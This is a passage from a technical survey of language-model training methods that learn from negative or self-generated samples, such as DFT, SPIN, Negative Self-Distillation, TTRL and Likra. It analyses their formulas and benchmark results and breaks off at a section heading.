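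With the moving average, the push against the sampled answers fades. Each question comes up once per pass over the data, so $u$ gets only two or three updates and still depends on its starting value of 1. The table shows the total push against the sampled answers on a question's first update, as a share of the push towards the demonstration.

| Sampled estimate $\hat g$ | No moving average | $\gamma = 0.85$ |
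|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 6% |

In the ablation, values of $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.95 gave averages between 62.5 and 62.8 across seven tests, but $\gamma = 1$ gave 52.5. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.2% to 22.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to a less accurate gradient. It is at least as plausible that the drop occurs because the penalty does not fade when $\gamma = 1$, since an unbounded penalty would cause this kind of damage.

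A variant called DFT2 scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and doesn't divide by the sampling probability, so it doesn't need the base model in memory during training. It divides the penalty among the sampled answers, giving more to those with higher scores. With $\tau = 0.3$ and two sampled answers scoring −0.5 and −0.8, the first gets 73% of the penalty and the second gets 27%.

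### DFT's gains

For their main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of 61,000 examples. DFT used only the winning answers, as demonstrations. The first five methods in the table started from the base model, and the last two also used the losing answers. The average covers seven tests.

| Training | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.7 | 61.8 |
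| SPIN | 23.1 | 57.8 |
| KTO on self-generated negatives | 38.1 | 59.5 |
| DFT | 51.2 | 62.8 |
| DFT2 | 51.2 | 62.6 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 47.7 | 63.0 |
| Imitation, then KTO | 51.9 | 63.0 |

DFT gained about one point over imitation and came within 0.2 points of the two-stage methods. With a separate set of 395,000 mathematics demonstrations, it scored 79.2% on GSM8K and 28.3% on MATH, compared with 77.7% and 28.2% for a published version of Mistral-7B trained by imitation. These gains are small, and DFT takes more computation than imitation because it also has to process the sampled answers.

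DFT's 5-point lead over SPIN is weak evidence that its loss is better. SPIN is meant for a model that has already been trained to imitate the demonstrations, and here it started from one that hadn't. SPIN scored lower than imitation almost entirely because of IFEval, which suggests that the model had never properly learned to follow instructions. DFT's loss includes an imitation term, so it can teach the model to imitate the demonstrations while also using the model's own answers as negatives.

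On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, DFT beat imitation and the methods that used self-generated negatives, but lost to DPO with preference data. Guo and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and that DFT's answers were shorter. But the score they report already adjusts for length, so this is a weak explanation for the loss to DPO.

### When the model's own answer is good

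One of the SPIN training prompts asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration gives buses as historically the most popular, with a caveat that it has no current data. The model's answer gives 55% for cars and percentages for other kinds of transport. After a round of training, its answer included no percentages and began with a caveat that it lacked up-to-date information. That is an improvement if the figures were invented. But the loss also penalised the model for naming cars, whether or not most commuters there drive.

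In theory, SPIN can tolerate good answers among the negatives. If an answer is as common among the demonstrations as in the model's output, it is the winner as often as the loser, so training has no net effect on its probability. But the datasets typically have one demonstration per prompt. When the model gives an equally good answer that is worded differently, training makes that answer less likely, and no other demonstration offsets this. DFT has the same problem, since its sum over all answers includes every correct way of saying that 9.9 is bigger.

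Liu and colleagues found that, on HH-RLHF test prompts, a reward model preferred the imitation-trained model's answer to the demonstration 40% of the time. If the training prompts are similar, about two in five unfiltered negatives are at least as good as the demonstrations they are paired with. After one round of SPIN, the figure was 79%, so most negatives in a second round would be better than the demonstrations. Reward models can be wrong, but the trend should hold for any method that works, because its negatives improve while the demonstrations stay the same.

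A model that merely matched the demonstrations would win about half of the comparisons, so the 79% also complicates the view that a fixed set of demonstrations limits SPIN's performance. Chen, Deng and colleagues accept this limit, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes SPIN as a way to recover a policy at the level of the demonstrations. The overshoot at small values of $\beta$ may explain why the figure is above half, because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's own answers.

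Penalising good answers seems to do moderate harm. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SPIN and Self-Contrast with one negative differed only in the similarity filter, which added about 0.2 points on MT-Bench and 3.7 percentage points to the win rate on HH-RLHF. Stricter filtering removed more good answers, but beyond a certain point the model got worse because the remaining negatives were off-topic or too obviously bad to learn from. Sampling many unfiltered negatives still beat DPO on MT-Bench.

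DFT relies on its prompt, rather than a filter, to get poor answers to use as negatives. Prompting for an unhelpful assistant gave an average score of 62.8, and prompting for a truthful one gave 62.4. The difference is small for opposite instructions, so either they barely changed the base model's answers or the quality of the negatives mattered little.

Spreadsheet formulas allow a more exact count because a program can run them. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) applies SPIN to a task in which the model turns a request into a formula. If the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5), SPIN penalises the model for writing A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, although both give the same result. In another example, SPIN may favour the addition and penalise SUM, which gives the model contradictory training signals. Xie reports that plain SPIN fails on this task for this reason.

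After training by imitation alone, Xie's model reproduced the reference formula exactly in 68.2% of test cases and got the right result in 81.1%. So about 41% of the formulas that differed from the reference still gave the right result, at least on the table in question. For the finished system, the share was 49%.

FormulaSPIN runs each of the model's formulas and compares the result with that of the reference. It drops formulas that fail to run and counts those with a wrong result fully as negatives. Formulas with the right result get a weight of 0.25 times their share of the remaining negatives, so if 30 of 100 have the right result, each of the 30 counts for 0.075. Xie keeps this weight above zero because the reference formulas are usually shorter and more conventional, and a mild penalty steers the model towards that style.

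FormulaSPIN, which also votes among several formulas at test time, got 87.1% of results right, 6 percentage points more than imitation. This matched DPO training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had labelled. But comparing results in this way amounts to having an answer checker, which most open-ended requests lack.

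## Training away from reasoning the model was prompted to spoil

Negative Self-Distillation (NSD) needs only questions. The model writes an instruction that would make it reason badly, and training moves it away from the words that this instruction makes more likely. Pei and colleagues report average gains of 2.3 to 7.5 points in mathematics, more than they got from three other methods. It is unclear why NSD helps, because unrelated Wikipedia text worked about as well as a bad instruction. The main results come from a mode in which the model normally skips long reasoning.

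### From a question to a penalty

NSD handles each question as follows:

1. The model being trained, called the student, writes one answer of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The student rereads the question and its answer, then writes an instruction of two or three sentences beginning "You are a student who". The instruction describes a bad habit and a tempting shortcut, and it forbids the check that would catch the mistake.
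3. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of every token in the answer twice. The first time its prompt contains only the question, which gives $p_{\text{ref}}$. The second time the prompt also contains the bad instruction, which gives $p_{\text{neg}}$. With the instruction, this copy is the negative teacher.
4. A gate measures how much more likely the instruction made each token:

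$$G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}})$$

5. Training lowers the probability of each token with an open gate, while a second term holds the student near the original model.

In the example about Roger's tennis balls, the instruction might describe a student who adds the numbers in a problem in the order they appear. Suppose the student writes "2" after "5 +". If the frozen copy gives "2" a probability of 0.3 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, the gate is 0.5. The tokens that follow, "= 7", are almost certain either way, so their gates are close to zero and they receive almost no penalty, unlike in NFT.

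NSD does not check whether the answer is right, so it penalises every token that the bad instruction made more likely, even in a correct answer. This assumes that such tokens do more harm than good on average.

### The penalty at one token

To avoid heavy penalties on tokens the model is sure of, such as punctuation, Pei and colleagues pass the plain unlikelihood loss through the logistic function $\sigma$ and multiply it by the gate. If $p$ is the student's probability for the token, this gives

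$$G\,\sigma\left(-\log(1-p)\right) = \frac{G}{2-p}$$

The penalty is bounded between $G/2$ and $G$. Before the gate is applied, its gradient with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$.

| Student's probability | Plain unlikelihood | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

At a probability of 0.9, the bounded version pushes about 12 times more weakly than the plain one, and at 0.99 about 100 times more weakly. The bounded version pushes hardest at a probability of two thirds. The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in the average update of negative sample reinforcement (NSR).

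The gate weakens the push further. If the instruction raises a comma's probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the gate is 0.05 and the push falls from 0.074 to 0.004. Pei and colleagues note that the probabilities of spaces and punctuation fluctuate slightly whenever the prompt changes, so the gate alone would not completely remove the push on them.

### Holding the student near its starting point

The second term in the loss is

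$$\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}} \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

Pei and colleagues describe this term as an estimate of the KL divergence between the original model and the student. Unlike a full KL divergence, it still has a gradient when the two models agree. Its gradient with respect to the sampled token's logit is $-\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(1-p)$, so training on it always makes that token more likely. Averaged over samples, the term draws the student towards the original model's most probable tokens instead of its whole distribution.

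It therefore also sets a threshold for the penalty. While the student still matches the original model, a token with probability 0.9 becomes less likely only if its gate exceeds about 0.012, and a token with probability 0.5 only if its gate exceeds about 0.023. Tokens that the bad instruction barely affects become slightly more likely.

The term is small, but training failed when Pei and colleagues removed it on Qwen3-4B. The student's distance from the original model fluctuated sharply, and the average gate fell steeply around step 120. This probably happened because the frozen copy can no longer provide useful gates once the student's writing has become very different from its own.

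### Three other sources of feedback

Pei and colleagues compared NSD with three methods that also train a model on its own answers. Like NSD, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses the model as its own teacher, but it requires worked solutions because the teacher's prompt includes one. Training then pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

Intuitor needs no solutions because it rewards confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the checker's verdict in GRPO with a score called self-certainty. For one next-token prediction over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is

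$$-\frac{1}{V} \sum_{v} \log\left(V\, p_v\right)$$

and an answer's reward is the average over its tokens. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0 and a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51. This reward raised Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with known answers. But correctness plays no part in the reward, so a model that confidently concludes that Roger has 12 balls also scores well.

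In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common result as correct, even if fewer than half the answers gave it. Answers with that result received a reward of 1 and the others received 0. With its long reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B improved its score on AIME 2024 from 26.9% to 46.7%. The model had trained on the test questions, but without their answers.

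### Gains on Qwen3

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for two passes over the questions in MATH. They switched off thinking mode for training and the main tests. The table shows the average change across seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 25.7 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| OPSD, with known solutions | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
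| Intuitor | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| TTRL | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| NSD | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |

NSD's gains on the two larger models are unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 5.4 to 9.5 points and 4.0 to 7.9 points. The gains were largest on competition problems. The 4B model rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500. Pass@8 also improved, by 7.2 points for the smallest model, 8.3 for the middle one and 9.7 for the largest, so NSD raised average accuracy without reducing the variety of answers.

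The comparison probably understates TTRL. Pei and colleagues used the MATH training questions instead of the test questions, which tests generalisation more fairly, but they also took only eight votes per question. Voting can work under similar conditions. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with seven votes per question, it reached 63.6% on MATH500, the same score as when it was trained with known answers.

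The three baselines don't include GRPO with an answer checker, which would have shown how much a non-thinking Qwen3 model can improve. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 25.2% to 70.2%. NSD raised the same model's score from 28.8% to 39.6%. GRPO had an answer key, different training questions and answers up to five times as long, so the gap can't be attributed to the answer key alone. Still, the comparison shows that NSD recovered only part of what the model could do.

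### When the most common answer is wrong

Training on majority votes works only if the most common answer is usually right. In the earlier example about Roger, the old policy gives 12 with probability 0.4, and 11 and 7 with probability 0.3 each. A vote over many samples will probably choose 12, so TTRL will reward the wrong answer and penalise the right one. Drawing more samples makes this outcome more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the false answer's share of the vote grows from round to round. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the risk is greatest on complex tasks, where the majority may share a systematic error.

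Wu and colleagues compared votes with correct labels on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The table includes BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Before training | Majority vote | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 56.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 33.6 | 62.7 |
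| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 |

With Qwen, voting produced 95% of the gain from correct labels on MATH500, but only 3% on the SynLogic puzzles. The Qwen model in the logic rows was trained on SynLogic puzzles, where the voted labels were mostly wrong, and this lowered its BBH score by 11.6 points.

Training on the test questions, as Zuo and colleagues did, didn't make voting work on SynLogic. After 30 steps, Qwen's accuracy had gone from 1.5% to 1.8%, and the most common of 16 answers was right only 5.2% of the time. As with NSR, Llama's results in mathematics make the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tasks less clear, because voting achieved 85% of the available gain there.

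One remedy is to mark an answer as right only when agreement is strong, as the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) does. That method also labels some answers as wrong without an answer key. But it's hard to know in advance when a vote is trustworthy, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when it is.

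NSD can't reward a popular wrong answer, because it never treats any answer as correct. But like NSR, it has no correct answer to train towards and depends on what the model has already learned. It would probably fail on SynLogic, as NSR did, but Pei and colleagues tested NSD only on mathematics.

### Bad instructions or longer reasoning

Pei and colleagues also tried replacing the negative teacher's bad instruction with a random Wikipedia passage, introduced as context that might be useful. On Qwen3-4B, the usual instructions gave an average gain of 7.8 points on four tests, and instructions written from the question alone gave 7.3. The Wikipedia version was competitive with both and cut the time per training step from 68 to 54 seconds.

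The paper reports more detailed results for a variant of NSD that treats each token's loss as a fixed penalty in a policy-gradient update. In this variant, Wikipedia text did better than tailored instructions at every size.

| Negative teacher's extra text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction based on the student's answer | +2.5 | +5.1 | +2.8 |
| Random Wikipedia passage | +5.0 | +5.9 | +5.8 |

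A Wikipedia passage doesn't describe a bad habit or forbid a check. Pei and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text degrades the model's reasoning more generally. If so, the gains don't depend on targeting the particular mistake a student is likely to make. Removing the instructions roughly doubled the gain at 8B as well as at 1.7B, which also weakens their explanation that the gain at 1.7B was small because larger models write better instructions.

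The gate is not very selective either. Pei and colleagues tested it using a division of tokens from *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which task tokens include numbers, operators and mathematical terms, and style tokens include punctuation and connecting words. With tailored instructions, the average gate was 3.4 times as large on style tokens as on task tokens. The ratio was 2.6 with Wikipedia text and 5.4 for OPSD's weights. NSD's penalties are thus less concentrated on style than OPSD's weights, but they still fall more heavily on wording than on calculation.

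This may not be a weakness if some of the wording matters. "Wait" counts as a style token, but Pei and colleagues also count it as a sign of useful reflection. In Qwen3-4B's answers to hard competition problems, "wait", "let me check" and similar expressions appeared 3.6 times per answer before training, 7.5 times after NSD, 2.2 times after OPSD and 0.8 times after Intuitor. On one problem about an 11-sided polygon, the original model failed all eight attempts and the NSD model succeeded in four. In the answer the paper describes, the NSD model tested several guesses, gave up guessing and reduced the problem to a quadratic equation.

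NSD may therefore work largely by restoring the longer reasoning that non-thinking mode leaves out. Qwen3-4B scores 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on and 23.8% with it off, so almost any training that makes it reason for longer could help. The counts of reflective expressions support this only in part. They rose from 1.7 to 8.1 on HMMT, another competition, where accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but they hardly changed on AIME 2024 (6.8 to 6.9), where accuracy rose by 12 points.

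Tests with thinking mode on provide better evidence. NSD's average gain on Qwen3-4B was 3.0 points with thinking mode on, compared with 7.5 with it off, and more than half of the 3.0 came from OlympiadBench. The score on that benchmark rose by 12.0 points, while the other six rose by 1.5 on average. The OlympiadBench result is suspicious because, before NSD training, the model scored slightly lower with thinking mode on (45.9%) than with it off (47.8%). Its longer answers may have hit the length limit or ended in a format that the grader rejected, and NSD may have fixed that problem without making the model better at mathematics.

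NSD's average gain on the three AIME tests and HMMT was 2.1 points in thinking mode, compared with 9.9 in non-thinking mode. High starting scores don't explain the smaller gain, since these tests left plenty of room for improvement even in thinking mode. Some of the difference could come from testing the model in a mode it had not trained in. Most likely, NSD mainly recovers reasoning the model could already do, with a smaller improvement beyond that.

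### Negative teachers that use known answers

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, also train a model away from a teacher, but their teacher sees a correct solution. They found that having the solution in the prompt makes words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" less likely, because the teacher has no need to search. OPSD passes this habit on to the student, who doesn't have the solution. Anti-Self-Distillation does the reverse by adjusting each token's GRPO score by

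$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{p_T}{p_S}\right) - \log 2\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A token that is ten times as likely with the solution loses 0.43. One that is a tenth as likely gains 0.15, and no token can gain more than 0.17.

Anti-Self-Distillation uses much more outside information than NSD. GRPO needs a checker with an answer key, and the solution comes from the dataset whenever the model has no correct answer of its own. Across five models, the method beat GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points on average, while self-distillation in the usual direction did worse than GRPO every time. Shen and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the tests, so all the scores are somewhat too high. The gain was smallest on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which had already been trained to reason at length.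 We would expect this if the method mostly restores deliberation.

Training the model away from a teacher helped whether the teacher was given a careless instruction, a Wikipedia passage or a correct solution. These prompts have little else in common. All three may make the model deliberate less, but there is direct evidence of this only for correct solutions. A useful control would be to give NSD's negative teacher a helpful instruction, such as to check every step. If training away from that teacher also helped, the flaws in the bad instructions would be very unlikely to explain the improvement.

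Moving away from a teacher is also unstable. Anti-Self-Distillation switches off its extra term when the teacher's entropy falls below 93% of its starting level. Without this cutoff, two Qwen models collapsed around step 90, although an Olmo model did not. RLRT, a method from Kim and colleagues, gives more credit to tokens that got a higher probability from the student than from a teacher with a correct solution. It limits the risk by doing this only on answers that a checker has accepted. When Kim and colleagues applied the same weighting to wrong answers, the answers kept getting longer and training collapsed around step 40. With the restriction, RLRT beat GRPO by 5.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over six tests, but by only 1.6 on non-thinking Qwen3-8B.

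RLCSD, the method of Pan and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that actual wrong answers are useful in a teacher's prompt. It compares a teacher prompted with a correct solution to the same teacher prompted with one of the student's own wrong answers, averaging over four wrong answers. Every prompt presents its answer as correct. Style changes caused by having any solution in the prompt should therefore largely cancel, leaving a signal closer to the difference between right and wrong. This signal changes the size of a token's GRPO score but never its sign.

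Pan and colleagues kept thinking mode on throughout, so their gains are less likely to come from recovering suppressed reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, RLCSD averaged 78.4% in mathematics and 68.2% on logic puzzles, compared with 77.0% and 63.1% for GRPO. Without the wrong answers, RLCSD's averages fell to 74.8% and 61.5%, both below GRPO's. RLCSD therefore needed the wrong answers to beat GRPO, though perhaps as much to cancel changes in style as to identify errors.

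*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) also contrasts a teacher that sees expert solutions with one that sees leaked answers, which encourage unjustified leaps to reach those answers. Of these methods, only NSD can train without known answers or solutions.

| Method | What the teacher sees | Direction of training | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSD | A bad instruction or unrelated text | Away from the teacher | Questions |
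| Anti-Self-Distillation | A correct solution and a verdict on the student's answer | Away from the teacher | Answer key, some dataset solutions |
| RLRT | A correct solution | Away from the teacher, on correct answers only | Answer key |
| RLCSD | A correct solution or the student's wrong answers | Towards the first and away from the second | Answer key, dataset solutions in the main runs |

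## Which wrong answers are worth training on

A model can learn more from some wrong answers than from others. On multiple-choice tests, training on plausible mistakes improved accuracy more than training on unrelated text did. In mathematics, a generator trained to write convincing wrong solutions produced better negative samples than ordinary sampling did, though the gains were small. Long wrong answers contain many sound steps, and penalties may work better when they are lighter on those steps. Models can sometimes even improve by imitating such answers.

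### Near misses on multiple-choice tests

Which of these is a compound: sodium, chlorine, table salt or salt water? The answer is table salt, and salt water is a near miss. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used questions like this from ARC-Challenge to measure what wrong answers add. They trained one copy of a model to imitate right answers and another to imitate wrong ones. Their method, Likra, scores each option by the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities:

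$$s(q,a) = \log \pi_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

Suppose the copy trained on right answers gives table salt a log-probability of −1.0 and salt water −0.8, so it would choose salt water on its own. If the copy trained on wrong answers gives them −2.0 and −0.6, subtracting gives scores of +1.0 and −0.2, and Likra chooses table salt. The two copies correspond to the positive and negative parts in NFT, but Likra trains separate parameters for the negative part. If each copy exactly matched the distribution of answers it was trained on, then by Bayes' rule the score would equal the log odds that the answer is right, plus a constant for each question.

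| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Much of Mistral's gain on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, came from going from 64 wrong answers to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since so few wrong answers could hardly have taught it much science.

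Of the wrong answers tested, near misses taken from the same question's options worked best. Wrong answers to other science questions worked less well, and unrelated HellaSwag endings such as "is playing the piano" worked worst. Even the unrelated endings brought accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from right answers alone. One possible reason is that both copies give common phrases a high probability, and subtraction cancels this regardless of which wrong answers were used.

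Training on near misses also helps a model tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers learned to do this without seeing any right answers, whereas imitating right answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones.

Likra can choose between given options but can't easily write its own answer. The wrong options may also have a recognisable style. A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, for example, so some of the gain there could come from detecting machine-written text.

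### A generator of convincing mistakes

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get mathematics problems wrong in a convincing way. They first trained a reward model to score right solutions above wrong ones. They then ran GRPO with the usual reward for correctness reversed:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\, s_{\text{RM}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{CoT}} & \text{well-formed, wrong result} \\ 0.5\, s_{\text{CoT}} & \text{well-formed, right result} \\ -1 & \text{badly formed} \end{cases}$$

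Here $s_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other score, $s_{\text{CoT}}$, is a language model's grade for relevance, consistency, following instructions and clean writing. A well-formed solution has the required layout and, according to another language-model judge, shows actual working. Without this condition, the generator could earn the reward for a wrong result by leaving out the answer.

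In one example, the reward model gave a convincing wrong solution a raw score of 3.34, higher than the 3.21 it gave a correct one. An ordinary wrong solution got −3.13. After rounding and rescaling, the two wrong solutions' scores would become $s_{\text{RM}}$ values of 1 and 0.07. If both got full marks for $s_{\text{CoT}}$, their total rewards would be 2 and 1.54, while a correct solution could get at most 0.5.

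Di and colleagues used the generator's mistakes as rejected answers in DPO, with the target model's own right answers as the preferred ones. They tested this on three models that had already been trained with GRPO. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, ARC-Challenge and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's averages are lower because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight.

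| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitating wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with a generator guided by a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO with the full generator | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the full generator's mistakes improved all three models, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. These scores don't support the abstract's figure of a 2.03% average improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning. The gain was about 2.0 points when Di and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B without first training it with GRPO.

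The advantage over ordinary wrong answers is larger, at 0.9 to 5.0 points, but part of it comes from GPQA-Diamond. After training with ordinary wrong answers, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama both scored 21.2% on that test, below the 25% expected from guessing. This may reflect a formatting problem. Without that test, Llama scored 0.7 points higher after training with ordinary wrong answers than with the generator's.

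It is also unclear whether plausibility caused the improvement. Di and colleagues found that the generator's mistakes got nearly the same reward-model scores as right solutions, but they had trained the generator to raise those scores. The kind of error also changed. Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic, while the generator's contained more false facts, theorems and definitions.

The method uses a reward model, so it falls outside the strict setting, and the reward model matters to its results. When Di and colleagues removed it and trained Qwen2.5-7B without prior GRPO, the mathematics average was 32.3, compared with 33.3 for the untrained model and 34.5 with the full reward.

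*DiARC* (2026) creates plausible mistakes more directly, for puzzles in which a model must infer the rule that turns one grid into another. It alters the correct output grid or edits the rule. This requires a task whose rules a program can manipulate.

### Imitating wrong reasoning

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained models to imitate wrong answers instead of avoiding them. The answers came from a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, rather than from the models being trained. The teacher answered questions from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tian and colleagues sorted the answers into right and wrong by their final result and dropped any longer than 8,192 tokens, which gave about 3,600 of each in mathematics and about 8,700 of each for MMLU.

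The table compares students trained on right or wrong mathematics answers. The general average covers MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and BBH.

| Student | Maths, trained on right | Maths, trained on wrong | General, trained on right | General, trained on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
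| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Outside mathematics, training on wrong answers gave much better results, averaging 12.0 points higher on the general tests. However, many of these answers may not have been wrong. Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics cases to a faulty answer key or a failure to read the answer correctly. If those classifications are right, 71% of the mathematics cases provide little evidence about learning from mistakes.

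Answer format may also have affected the scores. Before training, Llama scored 66.5% on MMLU but only 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing. For four of the five students, the gap between the two kinds of training was largest on MMLU-Pro.

The MMLU experiment is a better test because Gemini attributed only 23% of cases to a faulty key or a misread answer. Students trained on wrong MMLU answers scored an average of 2.0 points higher in mathematics than those trained on right ones. Excluding the small AMC test, all five students did better with wrong answers, the Qwen models by 0.6 to 1.5 points and Llama by 4.9. On the general tests, which were closer to the training data, right answers worked better for all four Qwen models. Imitating wrong answers therefore seems to help on other kinds of task, but much less than the mathematics experiment suggests.

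Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to the greater variety of wrong answers. Right solutions tend to follow a few patterns that a student model can memorise quickly, while wrong ones take longer to fit. They argue that this slower learning reduces overfitting. Students trained on wrong mathematics answers also had higher entropy while reasoning and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

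Their own method, GLOW, trains on right and wrong answers together and gives more weight to those the student is learning slowly. If an answer's loss fell by $\Delta$ since the previous pass over the data, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\left[1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, an answer whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. On the mixed mathematics data, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 52.7 to 55.2 and its general average from 65.6 to 67.3. The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, but early in training wrong answers made up to 75–80% of the most heavily weighted examples.

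Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, made a similar comparison with 19,000 right and 19,000 wrong answers to the same questions, so differences in the questions can't explain the results. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024 when trained on the wrong answers and 52.8% when trained on the right ones. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. The model evidently learned a good deal about solving hard problems from wrong answers, though less than from right ones.

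Two other papers also find that wrong answers, which developers usually discard, can be useful for training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered answers scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 correct answers among them scored 43.3%. Some of that gain could come from having more data, but the filter also removed many long attempts at hard problems. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong solutions from a stronger model can be better training material than correct solutions written by people, and suggests this is because the stronger model's solutions are closer to how the model being trained already writes.

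### Why imitation and penalties can both work

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and methods that make wrong answers less likely comes from a difference in who wrote the answers. When a model trains on its own fresh answers, making the wrong ones more likely makes the right ones less likely on average. This doesn't hold for a teacher's answers, from which a student that has rarely reasoned at length can learn how to break up a problem and check its work, even if it also picks up some mistakes.

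One of the teacher's wrong answers concerns a graph of the distance a driver covered in five hours. The teacher read each gridline as 40 miles instead of 20, so it got 320 miles and an average speed of 64 miles per hour, when the right speed is 32. The rest of its reasoning was sound. It added up the hourly distances, confirmed the total and divided by the correct time. A student trained on this answer learns to imitate many useful steps along with one mistake.

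The benefit should be smaller for a student that already reasons well. This fits Di and colleagues' results, where imitating wrong solutions after GRPO lowered all three averages. Yang and colleagues found that even imitating right answers could hurt such a model. When they applied RFT to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, its AIME 2024 score fell from 70.6% to 62.9%.

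Likra's wrong answers are only a few words long, so they contain almost no sound reasoning to learn from. The copy trained to imitate them became less likely to give right answers, and it was useful only because Likra subtracts its log-probabilities.

### Lighter penalties on sound steps

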